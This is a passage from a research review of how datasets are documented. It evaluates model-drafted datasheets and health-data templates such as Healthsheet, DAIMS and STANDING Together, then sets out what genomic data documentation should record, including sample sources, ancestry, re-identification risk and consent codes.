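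Arda and colleagues recommend that a model write the draft and the dataset's creators review it, concentrating on the fields where models do worst. That seems reasonable, but in one of their own checks, reviewers seem to have accepted much of whatever draft they were given. Volunteers redid the reference answers for ten papers, starting from drafts by a different model, GPT-5.4. Measured against the new answers, GPT-5.4's score on those papers rose from 0.673 to 0.930, while Sonnet 4.5's fell from 0.824 to 0.634. The ranking of the other systems barely changed, so the comparison between them holds up. A dataset's creators know far more than a volunteer with a paper and might catch more mistakes, but the study didn't test them.

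### When more context makes a description worse

*Less Is More?* (Gan, Das and colleagues, June 2026) appears to show that language models write better dataset descriptions when given less information. The study used 252 datasets from the London Datastore, a public data site. Four small models described each dataset three times, first from the title alone, then with the column names added, and finally with a few rows of data as well. Another model rated the descriptions from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as clarity, coverage and provenance.

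| Model | Change after adding column names | Further change after adding sample rows | Overall change from title only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | −0.073 | +0.031 | −0.042 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | −0.221 | +0.022 | −0.199 |
| Mistral (7B) | −0.158 | +0.060 | −0.098 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | −0.136 | +0.115 | −0.021 |

All four models did worse when given column names, and the sample rows only partly made up for it. Gan and colleagues think this is because a model given column names lists them, including unexplained abbreviations, and doesn't explain what the dataset is for. The effects are small on a five-point scale, but they are all in the same direction.

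The title-only descriptions were not necessarily more accurate, because the judge rated how good a description seemed without checking it against the data. Given only the title "Financial Capability and Child Poverty", Llama wrote a fluent account of the dataset's social importance and made up its variables and sources. With the sample rows, it correctly focused on the categories and geographical areas in the tables. A catalogue editor might prefer the first version, but its made-up details would be unacceptable in a datasheet. The lack of an accuracy check also affects the study's finding that the models' descriptions beat the publishers' own for between 73% and 93% of datasets. Gan and colleagues warn that the judge may give higher scores simply because of the way language models write.

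Anyone using a small model to describe a table should give it some of the rows as well as the column names, and should supply the dataset's purpose and provenance separately, because the model can't get those from the table.

### Which answers need the creators

Software should count a dataset's instances, missing values, duplicates and items per label. A few lines of code would have prevented the wrong totals in the faces and film-review datasheets.

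Explaining the numbers is harder to automate. In one of Google's cards, for a set of photographs with boxes drawn around people, nearly 40% of the labels for apparent age were "unknown". Software could have produced that figure, but the reviewers couldn't tell whether it was acceptable. The team attributed it to the small size of the boxes, 30% of which covered less than 1% of the image, and added a section on this to the card. Pushkarna and colleagues conclude that automation can improve on people's work for statistics, but that the reasons behind a decision are difficult to automate. Their readers strongly opposed automating answers that contained assumptions or rationales.

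Some facts that belong in a datasheet are recorded outside the data files. A model can draft answers about purpose, collection and labelling from a paper, and it could do the same for consent if the creators gave it the consent form. It can't recover what nobody recorded, such as why a hospital dropped certain patients or how much it paid people to label the scans. When a model leaves a field blank, a reader can't tell whether the paper omitted the information or the model missed it, so a person needs to mark which happened.

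A few of the questions are about commitments rather than existing facts, such as whether the hospital will keep old versions available, correct errors or accept outside contributions. A model can suggest wording, but someone with authority at the hospital has to decide what to promise.

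## What has to change for clinical and health data?

Hospitals record most of their data to treat patients and bill for the treatment. Gebru and colleagues' questions suit a planned dataset, such as a collection of faces, but are harder to answer for one that built up as a by-product of care. Since 2022, several groups have rewritten the questions for health data, and one has tried to cut them down.

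### What the general questions miss

The creators of a planned dataset decide what to measure, whereas a hospital doctor orders a blood test because a particular patient seems to need one. A missing result can therefore be a sign that the patient was fairly well. The general datasheet has a question about missing information, but a hospital database has many kinds of entry, each with its own reasons for gaps. For *Healthsheet*, Rostamzadeh, Mincu and colleagues (2022) interviewed 21 experts on health data. One said that many datasets are by-products, and that staff had added the descriptions and diagnosis codes to understand the patient rather than for research.

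Those codes make convenient labels because they are already in the records. But a patient with an undiagnosed illness has no code for it, and a model trained on the codes will learn to treat that patient as healthy. Definitions also vary, so two hospitals could both label their records carefully and still use the same term for different groups of patients. Another interviewee wanted to know whether "heart attack" in a given dataset meant a positive blood test or a set of symptoms, and warned that the choice can leave out women and ethnic minorities.

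Sometimes the label stands in for something nobody measured. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, cite an algorithm for allocating health care whose developers used patients' past costs as a proxy for their needs. The health system had spent too little on Black patients, so the algorithm systematically underestimated how ill they were. A datasheet could have correctly stated that the label was cost and that the figures contained no errors, and readers would still have had to work out for themselves that cost was a poor measure of need.

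Equipment causes similar problems. Pulse oximeters, which clip onto a finger to estimate oxygen in the blood, read too high on darker skin. If a hospital scans its healthy patients on one scanner and its sick patients on another, the scanner is a confounder, because a model can score well by recognising which scanner was used. The general datasheet has a question about instruments, but none about whether the instruments differed between patients.

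A clinical datasheet also has to explain who was included in the data and how staff described them. Trials have entry criteria, and some hospitals see only patients referred by another doctor. The standard disability scale for multiple sclerosis, a disease of the nervous system, came from studying men whom the US Army had hospitalised during the Second World War. One interviewee complained of having to ask data providers whether "sex" meant sex at birth or the patient's own account of their gender.

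Documentation matters even more when access to the data is controlled. Anyone can open the film reviews and look for problems, but a researcher who wants hospital records may first have to take a course and sign an agreement. Until then, the researcher has only the documentation to judge whether the data are worth requesting.

### Healthsheet

Rostamzadeh and colleagues at Google Research drafted a health version of the datasheet, discussed it with the 21 experts and revised it. The revised version has 83 questions in 11 sections, according to *Dataset documentation for responsible AI* (Heinke, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

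| Topic | What Healthsheet adds |
|---|---|
| Versions | Which version the document describes, what changed, and which versions by other researchers are in wide use |
| Recruitment | Who could take part, in which languages, and whether a disability could have kept people out |
| Patient groups | Who recorded each person's sex or ethnicity, why, and whether the person can correct it |
| Devices | The make and model of scanners, monitors or phones |
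| Labels | Which definition of the illness applies, whether a firm test such as a biopsy confirmed it, how many people labelled each item and how well they agreed |
| Limits on use | The number of hospitals and devices, changes over time, and possible confounders |

The recruitment questions came partly from looking at a phone app that tests people with multiple sclerosis. The disease often causes tremor and poor eyesight, which make a phone harder to use. The data could therefore leave out some of the people with the worst symptoms, which would make the disease look milder than it is.

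Interviewees disagreed about a draft question on the demographics of the team that made the dataset. Most wanted to keep it, and one dataset creator reported that public datasets attract a more diverse set of researchers. A critic replied that a dataset on cystic fibrosis, which mainly affects white people, is still a dataset on cystic fibrosis whoever collected it. This critic would rather have known how the team defined its labels. Rostamzadeh and colleagues decided to ask about both demographics and expertise, but the template in their appendix includes only the question on expertise.

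To test the questionnaire, they filled it in for three public datasets that other people had created: the phone app's data, a set of clinical-trial records on multiple sclerosis, and MIMIC-III. MIMIC-III is a widely used database of 46,520 intensive-care patients treated at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012.

Parts of the MIMIC-III example are useful. It records that the hospital changed its computer system in 2008, which could explain why a model trained on earlier patients does worse on later ones. It explains why nobody asked the patients for consent: the project did not affect their care, and the creators had removed identifying details. It also sets out the terms of access, which include a course on research with human subjects and a ban on commercial use.

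But in more than a dozen answers, Rostamzadeh and colleagues reported that they couldn't find some or all of the information. The gaps include the devices, the criteria for including patients, and whether anyone had told the patients about the data collection. The section on labels, which many of the interviewees cared about most, is blank in the published example because MIMIC-III comes without labels and researchers define their own.

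The example also contains errors. The answer about which patients the creators excluded gives the criteria of a later study of people coming off ventilators, which used a successor dataset, MIMIC-IV. Anyone relying on it would think MIMIC-III left out children and most other intensive-care patients. Another answer explains "gender" as "genotypical sex", which implies a genetic test, although the team had found little information on how the hospital recorded such details. The interviewee had complained about this same confusion.

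Rostamzadeh and colleagues acknowledged they were outsiders and proposed that a dataset's owners confirm every answer. Owners would know more, but the work is still heavy. Heinke and colleagues needed more than 15 people and over two months to finish a Healthsheet for their own dataset. All 21 interviewees said they would use Healthsheets if datasets came with them. That is encouraging, but their interviewers had designed the Healthsheet, and nobody tested whether using one would help them choose better data.

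### Adding data checks and legal fields

Zargari Marandi, Frahm and Milojevic (2025), in *Datasheets for AI and medical datasets (DAIMS)*, started with the task of preparing a table of patient data for analysis. Working at Copenhagen University Hospital, they reworded Gebru and colleagues' questions in more familiar medical terms and wrote instructions for answering them. They also added a checklist of 24 items, software that can check the first 15, and a flowchart for choosing a machine-learning method.

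The software can look for duplicate rows, patients without an identifier, and values outside the permitted range. People have to check the rest, including whether the definition of a variable changed over the years and whether any names remain in the table. The permitted ranges come from a data dictionary, which lists each variable with its unit, type and typical measurement error, for example ±5 mmHg for blood pressure. Including the measurement error is an improvement. Zargari Marandi and colleagues point out that researchers seldom report it, although they need it to work out how uncertain a prediction is for one patient.

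Some of the checks could do damage if a team applied them mechanically. One item is to remove outliers "that do not reflect normal conditions", but very sick patients often have extreme values. The sample dictionary gives the range for creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood, as 0 to 1.5 mg/dL. People with failing kidneys can have several times that, so a team that copied the range would flag the patients who matter most for a kidney model. Another item is to group rare categories, which could turn several small ethnic groups into "other". The score also counts every item equally, so a table that still contained patients' names could get 23 out of 24.

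Zargari Marandi and colleagues describe no trial of DAIMS on a real dataset or with users. A trial might have caught an inconsistency in the sample dictionary, which lists "Negative" and "Positive" as the only categories for diagnosis but gives "Diabetes" as an example of an entry.

*Datasheets for Healthcare AI* (Siddik and Pandit, 2024) focuses more on bias and the law. Its form has 55 fields in ten sections and comes in JSON, a text format that most software can read. Dataset creators state which laws apply, how sensitive the data are, how easily someone could re-identify the patients, and whether anyone has carried out an impact assessment. They also rate how likely the mix of ages, genders and ethnic groups is to cause bias, and suggest what later users should do about it.

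Gebru and colleagues had cut their questions about legal compliance. Siddik and Pandit argue that datasheets should cover the law again, because anyone who reuses health data in Europe has duties under the General Data Protection Regulation and the newer AI Act and needs documents to show compliance. That seems a good reason to name the relevant laws and attach an assessment. The bias ratings are more doubtful, because bias depends on how the data are used. A set of adult chest scans might deserve "low" for an adult clinic and "high" for a children's hospital, but the creators have to enter a single value.

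Siddik and Pandit searched Hugging Face and a similar site, Kaggle, for datasets to test the form on, but found none with enough documentation. They invented datasets instead, choosing scenarios that would fill every field. This helped them fix an ambiguous date format and settle on standard terms for likelihood, but it couldn't show which fields a real hospital would leave blank. They call for testing in real healthcare settings. Their survey of earlier work also has gaps. They say they found no approach adapted to clinical research, although Healthsheet had come out two years before. Their comparison table marks the general datasheet as having no demographic information, but it has a question about subgroups.

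### Who is in the data, and who is missing

Alderman and colleagues' STANDING Together recommendations cover what dataset creators should disclose but leave the format open. Eighteen are for people who document health datasets, and 11 are for people who use them.

Creators should describe the groups in the dataset, explain how they chose the categories, and name any groups they expected to find but didn't, with the reason if they know it. For instance, people with limited mobility may be missing from a trial because they couldn't get to the screening appointment. Creators should also say whether patients chose their own categories or staff assigned them, whether anyone merged categories afterwards, and how many entries read "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say".

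The MIMIC-III example shows why that last figure needs explaining. It puts 14.04% of patients under "Other", almost as many as the Asian, Black and Hispanic patients together (14.97%). The patients listed as "Other" may have belonged to smaller groups or declined to answer, or perhaps nobody asked them. A developer can learn very little from such a category about whether a model works for everyone.

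Alderman and colleagues also want creators to report missing data separately for each group, because an overall figure can hide a large difference. Suppose a dataset has 9,000 patients from one group, 5% of whom lack a scan, and 1,000 from another, 40% of whom lack one. Only 8.5% of patients lack a scan overall, but a model would have just 600 scans to learn from in the second group, and those might come from the patients who found it easiest to reach a hospital.

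Under other recommendations, creators should point out device measurements that are less accurate for some groups, and any labels that are proxies or depend on somebody's discretion. They should also say what they did to reduce the resulting bias.

More detail can put patients at risk. In some countries, a record of someone's sexual orientation could lead to prison or execution. Where there is such a danger, Alderman and colleagues recommend publishing totals for each group and leaving the details out of individual records. A developer can then see how many people of each group are in the data but can't test a model on each group separately.

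The recommendations for dataset users cover what creators can't know. A developer should identify in advance which groups the product might serve badly, report its performance for each group with a measure of uncertainty, and plan how to monitor the risks. This addresses the main weakness of Siddik and Pandit's ratings, because here the person judging the bias has a particular use in mind.

Alderman and colleagues compiled the list using the Delphi method, in which experts vote on proposals over several rounds and see revised versions in between. The three online rounds had 194, 106 and 71 participants, and 26 people then met in Birmingham for two days. Online, an item would be dropped only if 75% of voters opposed it, and none was. Alderman and colleagues concede that tired respondents may simply have accepted most items. Participants at the meeting applied a stricter rule, requiring 70%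 in favour, and they removed three items and added one. Patients and members of the public took part throughout, whereas Healthsheet's designers had named the lack of patient involvement as something to improve.

All this is good evidence that a wide range of people want the information, but the study did not test whether the information leads to fairer models. *The value of standards for health datasets in artificial intelligence-based applications* (Arora, Alderman and colleagues, 2023), the review and survey that preceded the voting, found that experts generally favoured guidelines but had mixed views on how to put them into practice.

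Alderman and colleagues suggest using their recommendations alongside a datasheet or a Healthsheet, but a completed Healthsheet would leave many of them unmet. Heinke and colleagues split the 18 recommendations for creators into 51 pieces of information and looked for each in five formats. Healthsheet included the most, with 29, and Google's data card the fewest, with 16. Thirteen were missing from all five, including the creators' competing interests. These counts depend on how strictly one matches the wording. For example, Heinke and colleagues list bias from labelling as missing from every format, but Healthsheet has a closely related question about subjective judgements that could make labels inconsistent. A hospital could start from Healthsheet and add the missing items, though this would make a long form longer.

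### Which questions could researchers do without?

Bottomly, Suciu and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Data Manifest*, wanted a shorter form. They argue that computational researchers designed the existing templates for data intended for machine learning, whereas most large biomedical datasets were made for other purposes. A cancer laboratory that deposits its results in a public archive has no prediction task in mind, so it has little to say about benchmarks or recommended test sets. Bottomly and colleagues would leave those questions to the people who later train models and ask the laboratory only about the data.

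They first compared Healthsheet, data cards and a third template, DescribeML, field by field, and also reviewed the general datasheet. This gave them 136 distinct fields, which they cut to 100 by merging related fields and removing any that belonged in a description of a model. They kept the 17 fields on general information without a vote and asked researchers to rate the other 83. The researchers belonged to a US network of five academic medical centres that studies why cancers become resistant to treatment.

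Twenty-seven people responded, and Bottomly and colleagues excluded four who had answered too few questions. They divided the remaining 23 into two groups of roughly equal size: data managers and computational staff, who mostly handle and analyse data, and bench and clinical scientists, who mostly produce them. They scored "essential" as 5, "less essential" as 3 and "non-essential" as 0. If a respondent marked a field as unclear, that answer was left out of the field's average. They treated a field as relevant to a group if it averaged at least 4.

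| Relevant to | Fields | Of these, clear to at least 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups | 27 | 12 |
| Data managers and computational staff only | 21 | 8 |
| Bench and clinical staff only | 6 | 2 |
| Neither group | 29 | 6 |
| Total | 83 | 28 |

Forty-eight fields were relevant to the data managers and computational staff, and 33 to the bench and clinical staff. Only 12 were both relevant and clear to both groups. One field, the dates of the last and next updates, got the top score of 5 from each group, but a quarter of the data managers and computational staff found it unclear.

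Inter-rater agreement, or how often people labelling the same item give the same answer, produced one of the widest gaps. The data managers and computational staff considered it relevant, while the bench and clinical staff rated it below 3. Bottomly and colleagues suggest that clinicians may see disagreement as a normal part of reading medical images. If so, the people who know most about the disagreement are the least likely to think of mentioning it, and a model's developer may not realise that the labels are contested.

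The exact counts deserve little weight. Three of the 23 respondents had never heard of basic data management ideas and skipped the ratings, which leaves at most 20 people, or about ten in each group. In a group of ten, one person switching from "essential" to "non-essential" lowers the average by half a point, and a single "unclear" takes a field below 95%. All the respondents came from one consortium, so hospital managers or public-health researchers might have chosen differently. Bottomly and colleagues call the study formative and want larger ones. The finding that the two groups have different priorities is easier to believe, partly because Rostamzadeh and colleagues noticed a similar difference, with clinicians raising devices and entry criteria and machine-learning researchers raising versions and composition.

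The finished Biomedical Data Manifest has 73 items: the 17 general fields, the 54 that at least one group considered relevant, and two questions that let people skip parts that don't apply. Readers can filter it to show the fields that matter most to their role. Even with this many items, it may well be quicker to complete than a datasheet, because its fields are narrower than a datasheet's questions and many people will skip some, but Bottomly and colleagues did not time anyone completing it. They reworded the 32 relevant fields that some respondents had found unclear, but did not test the new wording.

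Choosing fields by popularity also risks dropping important ones. One of the 29 fields that neither group considered relevant was the distribution of sensitive characteristics, such as a chart of patients by ethnicity. Bottomly and colleagues accepted its removal because such charts make the document bigger and are hard for software to use. But in the STANDING Together recommendations, the make-up of the patient groups is the most important thing for creators to disclose. A table of percentages would take up little room and software could read it, so there is a good case for restoring this field despite the vote.

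The argument for leaving the documentation of labels to later users is stronger, and MIMIC-III supports it. Its creators supplied no labels, so they could not have reported how well labellers agreed. Researchers who define "acute kidney injury" in those records should document the definition they used. They still depend on the hospital for facts such as which staff entered the diagnosis codes and whether billing rules changed. A form for data that wasn't created for machine learning can drop the questions about benchmarks, but it should keep the ones the hospital needs to answer.

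## What should a datasheet for genomic data say?

Most sequencing machines read a person's DNA in hundreds of millions of short pieces. Software then uses these pieces to find variants, which are differences between the person's DNA and a standard human sequence. The resulting list of variants depends on many choices made in the laboratory and in the software, and the general datasheet has no questions about most of them. In October 2026, a team from Bridge2AI published recommendations that cover these choices in detail but leave out much of what a datasheet contains.

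### From a sample to a list of variants

Genomic data starts with a sample of blood, saliva or tissue. Taking blood requires a needle and usually a visit to a clinic. People can provide saliva at home and post it, but it contains DNA from bacteria in the mouth. Hospitals often preserve tumour samples in formalin, which damages DNA more than freezing does.

The laboratory then extracts the DNA and checks its quality. When Yao, Akinrinade and colleagues (2020) did this for a Canadian heart-disease biobank in *Quality of whole genome sequencing from blood versus saliva derived DNA*, they rejected 46% of 502 saliva samples and 6% of 531 blood samples. Users need to know how many samples the laboratory rejected and why, because the remaining people may not be typical. Young children, for example, find it harder to follow the instructions for giving saliva, so a saliva-based dataset could include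 too few of them.

In the next step, library preparation, technicians break the DNA into short pieces and attach synthetic tags required for sequencing. They often copy the pieces many times, which can introduce errors. If they want only certain genes, they use a kit to select them, and users then need a list of the regions the kit covers. Without that list, users can't tell a gene that wasn't sequenced from one with no variants.

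The machine then reads the pieces. Yao and colleagues used reads of 150 letters and aimed to cover each position 30 times on average, a depth of coverage written as 30x. Depth matters because people have two copies of most of their DNA, and a variant is often on only one of them. If each read is equally likely to come from either copy, five reads will all miss the variant about 3% of the time, ten reads about 0.1% of the time, and 30 reads less than once in a billion times.

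Even when the average depth is high, though, some regions can have few reads. One saliva sample passed all the DNA quality checks and reached an average depth of 22.6x, but only 64% of its genome had a depth of at least 20x, compared with 94% for the same person's blood. Users therefore need to know how evenly the reads are spread as well as the average depth.

In the alignment step, software finds where each read fits on a reference genome, the standard human sequence. Yao and colleagues used the hg19 version. Many positions have different numbers in the newer version, GRCh38, so anyone who merges lists based on the two versions without converting the positions will compare unrelated pieces of DNA.

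Finally, a variant-calling program uses all the reads covering a position to determine whether the person has a variant there. Different programs can produce different results from the same reads. To find large duplications and deletions, Yao and colleagues used one program for two of the five people they studied closely and a different program for the other three. This doesn't affect comparisons between one person's blood and saliva, but someone pooling the results for all five would need to know about the difference in programs.

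### The Bridge2AI recommendations

*Bridge2AI recommendations for AI-ready genomic data* (Cannon, Goar and colleagues, 2026) lists the information that should accompany sequencing data. The Bridge2AI programme uses "AI-ready" to mean prepared and described well enough for sound and ethical use in machine learning. A count of the paper's tables gives 55 fields at three main levels. A "must" field is essential for understanding or reusing the data, a "should" field makes the data considerably more useful but may not be available for every study, and a "may" field is optional.

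| Level | Fields | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Must | 32 | Storage conditions, sequencing platform, reference genome with checksum, software versions, depth of coverage |
| Must, if applicable | 3 | Diagnosis, whether the tissue was healthy or diseased, regions covered by a targeted test |
| Should | 19 | Genetic ancestry, sex assigned at birth, estimated contamination |
| May | 1 | Quality score for each genotype |

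The fields are precise. For the reference genome, for example, creators have to give the name, version, source and a checksum computed from the sequence itself. A name such as "GRCh38" isn't enough, because it has had several releases and laboratories sometimes adapt them. If two laboratories report the same checksum, they used the same reference, even if they gave it different names.

Creators must also record the versions and settings of their software, any changes they made to it, and the computing environment it ran in. They must supply the processing history in a machine-readable form, such as an RO-Crate.

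Even the variants need a standard description, because two programs may record the same variant at different positions. If a person is missing one letter from a run of six identical DNA letters, for example, nobody can tell which of the six is gone. Cannon and colleagues recommend a format that gives each variant one standard description and an identifier computed from it, so that software can match records of the same variant.

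The levels rest on expert consensus within the Bridge2AI team. Cannon and colleagues report no outside vote like the one behind the STANDING Together recommendations, and no test of how many fields a typical laboratory could fill in. Some levels changed within a year. The preprint, *Bridge2AI Recommendations for AI-Ready Genomic Data* (Cannon, Goar and colleagues, 2025), made the computing environment a "should" and diagnosis a "must" for every sample, and had no field for contamination. The changes are sensible, since a sample from a healthy volunteer, for example, has no diagnosis to report.

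The article's tables also omit a requirement stated in its text, that creators identify the run and the pool in which each sample was sequenced. Samples sequenced together often share distortions introduced by the machine, so this information helps users spot false patterns. Anyone who builds a form from the tables will leave it out.

Cannon and colleagues require exact dates and places for collecting, preparing and sequencing samples, but a date and a hospital could be enough to identify someone with a rare disease. Cannon and colleagues therefore suggest giving as much detail as consent and the institution's rules allow. *Standards in the Preparation of Biomedical Research Metadata* (Caufield, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes a Bridge2AI project that shifts dates to protect patients. An arbitrary batch number would often be enough, because it shows which samples were processed together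 without revealing when.

The recommendations mainly cover short reads and small variants. Newer methods that read long stretches of DNA or examine single cells need additional fields, which Cannon and colleagues leave for future work.

### What the datasheet and the recommendations each leave out

The 55 fields cover some parts of a datasheet thoroughly and others hardly at all.

| Part of the datasheet | What the genomic recommendations add | What only the datasheet covers |
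|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Analyses performed | Why the dataset exists and who paid for it |
| Composition | Sample type, ancestry, depth and other quality measures | Whom the sample represents, links between instances, whether people could be identified |
| Collection process | Storage, dates, places, library preparation, sequencing machine | Who did the work and for what pay, ethical review, notice and consent |
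| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | Reference genome, software versions and settings | How people assigned labels |
| Uses | Nothing | Past uses, possible harms, tasks to avoid |
| Distribution | File formats | Licence, third-party restrictions, export controls |
| Maintenance | A contact address | Corrections, updates, old versions, limits on keeping data |

The general datasheet mentions genetic data only once, as an example of sensitive data, and has no question about sequencing depth. A careful dataset creator could report depth in the answer about errors and noise, but someone could easily answer all 50 questions without mentioning it.

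Cannon and colleagues agree that datasets should come with information on consent and clinical phenotypes (observable traits such as a diagnosis or a test score), but they leave both out of scope to keep their recommendations focused on sequencing. Their tables have fields for diagnosis and phenotypes but no guidance on defining them. Healthsheet's questions about labels would fill this gap.

Neither document has a specific question about families. Siblings share about half the DNA that varies between people, so a model may score well partly by recognising families split between the training and test data. The general datasheet has a question about relationships between instances, but its examples are film ratings and social networks. The creator of a genomic dataset should use that question to say which participants are related and whether the recommended split keeps families together.

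The two documents also differ in scale. Most of the genomic fields describe one sample, so they fit naturally in a table with a row for each sample, while a datasheet describes the whole dataset in a few pages. "Most samples came from blood and some from saliva" would be a correct answer in a datasheet, but it would leave out the most important fact if nearly all the saliva came from people with the disease.

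### When a model learns to recognise saliva

Cannon and colleagues illustrate this danger with an autism project. In the version printed with the preprint, two centres sequenced DNA mostly from blood but sometimes from saliva, and the share of saliva samples differed between them. They also used different sequencing chemistry and different software for alignment and variant calling.

The researchers trained a model on the genomes and 27 measures of the participants' development, without metadata on these technical differences. The links it found between genes and traits came mostly from those differences. A second model, which included the metadata, filtered these links out and found several new ones that the researchers considered promising.

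This case is weak evidence and is better read as an illustration than as an experiment, because Cannon and colleagues don't give the number of participants, the names of the models or any measure of how well either model performed. In the article's summary, they attribute the false findings to saliva and blood. In the longer account, they also cite chemistry and software, and they trace most of the false links to features such as runs of repeated letters and variants that appeared at only one centre.

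Saliva samples could be more common among autistic participants than among the people they are compared with. *Contaminating DNA in human saliva alters the detection of variants* notes that taking blood can be difficult and distressing for people with developmental or behavioural conditions. Combining studies can create the same imbalance. SPARK (2025), a large US autism study, collects saliva, whereas the Australian Autism Biobank's *For researchers* lists whole blood from 115 unaffected controls. Anyone who compared SPARK's autistic participants with those controls would also be comparing saliva with blood.

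Researchers disagree about how much sequencing DNA from saliva affects the results. *Metagenome-assembled genomes enhance bacterial read decontamination and variant calling in oral samples* reports that reads from mouth bacteria sometimes align to the human reference by mistake, which can distort the variant calls. But *Validated WGS and WES protocols proved saliva-derived gDNA as an equivalent* concludes that saliva can be considered as good as blood with strict procedures.

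Yao and colleagues' comparison of blood and saliva from the same five people helps explain how both could be right. In the saliva, an average of 10.7% of reads matched only mouth bacteria, compared with 0.09% in the blood. One badly contaminated sample raised the average, and with so few people the difference wasn't statistically significant. Software still found over 95% of the blood's single-letter variants in the saliva, and about 90% of the rare ones, but only 76% of the large duplications and deletions. In the three people who had already had genetic tests, it found the variants of interest in both blood and saliva.

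This is reassuring for a doctor looking for a particular variant. But each person had about 3.7 million single-letter variants, so a 5% difference would be about 185,000 variants, and a model that searches for any pattern separating two groups might need only a few of those.

An invented example shows how misleading the result could be. Suppose that a dataset has 1,000 people with autism (cases) and 1,000 without (controls). Of these, 900 cases and 100 controls gave saliva, and everyone else gave blood. A model that learns nothing about autism but labels every saliva sample "case" and every blood sample "control" is right for 900 cases and 900 controls:

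(900 + 900) ÷ 2,000 = 90%

If the creators pick the test set at random from the same people, it will have the same imbalance, so the model will score about 90% on it too, but the model would miss every case at a clinic that takes blood from everyone.

With a record of each sample's source, a user can test the model on the saliva samples alone. The model would give all 1,000 people in that group the same answer, exposing the problem. The user could also train a new model on equal numbers of cases and controls from each source. But if every case had given saliva and every control blood, the user could not separate the two effects, even with complete documentation.

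Following the recommendations might not always reveal this. The compulsory field for sample type has examples as broad as "tissue" and "cell culture", while the more informative fields, for the part of the body and for contamination, are only recommended ("should"). The compulsory sampling protocol would probably mention saliva, but a program might not find it there. A genomic datasheet should include a small table that counts samples by source, diagnosis and sequencing centre. Neither the general questions nor the recommendations call for one, though anyone with the sample-level records could produce it in minutes.

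### Ancestry and race

Genetic ancestry is an estimate of where a person's ancestors lived, usually made by comparing the person's DNA with that of reference groups. Self-reported race is the category a person chooses on a form, and the choices vary from country to country. Cannon and colleagues want dataset creators to distinguish the two and to explain how they worked out any value that participants didn't report themselves. They also distinguish sex assigned at birth, gender identity and genotypic sex, which is based on the chromosomes.

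Ancestry matters because many harmless variants are more common in some populations than in others. Take an invented variant that has no effect on health. In population A, 40% of people carry it, and in population B, 10% do. If a study has 1,000 cases, 800 of them from A, and 1,000 controls, only 200 of them from A, the carriers are:

- cases: 320 from A and 20 from B, or 34%
- controls: 80 from A and 80 from B, or 16%

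The variant seems to be twice as common in people with the disease, although the two are unrelated. Comparing cases and controls within each population removes this false association but requires a record of ancestry.

Self-reported race is a poor substitute for genetic ancestry because people who choose the same category can have very different ancestors. But race may be the better measure for finding out whether a study recruited fairly or whether doctors treated groups differently.

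Cannon and colleagues say a datasheet "should" report ancestry, because a dataset can be interpreted without it. There is a good case for making this a "must" for human data that will train a medical model. Creators who didn't collect ancestry information can often estimate it from the sequences.

*GV-Rep* (2024), a large collection of human variants for testing genomic models, doesn't include ethnicity or sex. According to the paper that introduces it, adding them would let users check whether models work equally well for different groups, especially those that genomic databases tend to under-represent.

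### Could someone identify the people in the data?

The general datasheet asks whether individuals can be identified from the data. For genomic data, it isn't enough to answer that names were removed, because DNA can identify the person it came from and lead to relatives who never took part. In 2018, police identified the Golden State Killer by matching DNA from a crime scene to distant relatives on a public genealogy website.

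It doesn't take much DNA to single someone out. Consider positions where two versions of a letter are equally common. A person has two copies, so there are three possible combinations, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The chance that two unrelated people have the same combination is:

(1/4)² + (1/2)² + (1/4)² = 3/8

For 20 independent positions, the chance is (3/8)²⁰, or about 1 in 330 million. Real positions fit these assumptions less well, but a genome has millions to choose from.

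Data on gene activity can also identify people, even when they contain no DNA sequence. Some variants make a gene more or less active, and researchers publish lists of these links. An attacker could use such a list to guess a person's variants from their gene activity, then look for the closest match in a second dataset that includes names. If the first dataset includes diagnoses, the attacker would then learn that person's illness. According to GenomeWeb's *Participant Health Privacy at Risk From Single-Cell RNA Sequencing Data, Study Suggests* (2024), researchers have shown that people in single-cell gene activity datasets are vulnerable to this type of linking attack.

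An attacker would still need some skill, a motive and a second dataset. Access rules and contracts can reduce the risk, and *Sociotechnical safeguards for genomic data privacy*, by Wan, Hazel and colleagues, reviews legal protections alongside technical ones. A useful datasheet answer would therefore describe both. For example, a creator might write: "The public files give gene activity but not DNA reads. Approved researchers can obtain the reads after agreeing not to identify anyone. We have not tested whether the public files could be linked to other databases."

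### Turning consent into codes

Participants may have agreed to some kinds of research and not others. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, an international standards group, has a set of standard codes for recording these limits, called the Data Use Ontology. The Wellcome Sanger Institute describes the group's work in this area as creating tools to communicate who can access a dataset and for which purposes.

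Each dataset gets a main code, such as general research, health research or research on a named disease. Creators can then add conditions, for instance that only non-profit organisations may use the data or that users need ethical approval. If a dataset is coded "disease-specific research" (with autism as the disease) and "non-profit use only", software can reject requests from a diabetes study or a drug company.

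Cannon and colleagues recommend including permissions like these and cite the ontology, but they don't give the ontology its own field. Adding its codes to a datasheet would be easy and would help people who search many datasets at once.

The codes can't replace the wording that participants saw. Suppose a university wants to use the autism data to train a general model of the human genome, which might later help with autism and many other conditions. It isn't obvious whether this counts as autism research, and people who signed the form in 2010 were probably never asked. Mistakes about the scope of consent can cause serious harm. This happened when members of the Havasupai Tribe gave blood for diabetes research and researchers used it to study other topics. A good datasheet would include the consent wording for people to read, along with the codes for software to process.

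### Two published datasheets

Some genomic datasets already have datasheets, including GenoTEX, a benchmark for testing whether AI agents can find genes linked to a disease or other trait. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) built it from 911 public datasets with 152,415 samples. The data are gene-activity measurements, the kind for which biologists drew up MIAME. Nine trained bioinformaticians worked through 1,384 problems to produce reference answers.

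UIUC DREAM Lab's *GenoTEX Datasheet* answers 44 of the 50 general questions, and many of the answers are good. It gives the exact search rules, which select up to ten datasets per trait from the main public archive, each with between 30 and 10,000 samples. It explains who produced the reference answers and warns against treating them as established truth or using them for medical decisions without further tests.

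Five of the six missing answers are to the questions on collecting data from people: whether the data came from them directly, whether anyone told them about the collection, whether they consented, whether they can withdraw, and whether anyone has analysed the effects on them. The sixth is to the question about old versions. The answer to the question about pay is that the "available materials" don't include this information, which is odd in a datasheet from the team that ran the project. The datasheet also mentions alignment to a reference genome but not the version, and it doesn't cover ancestry.

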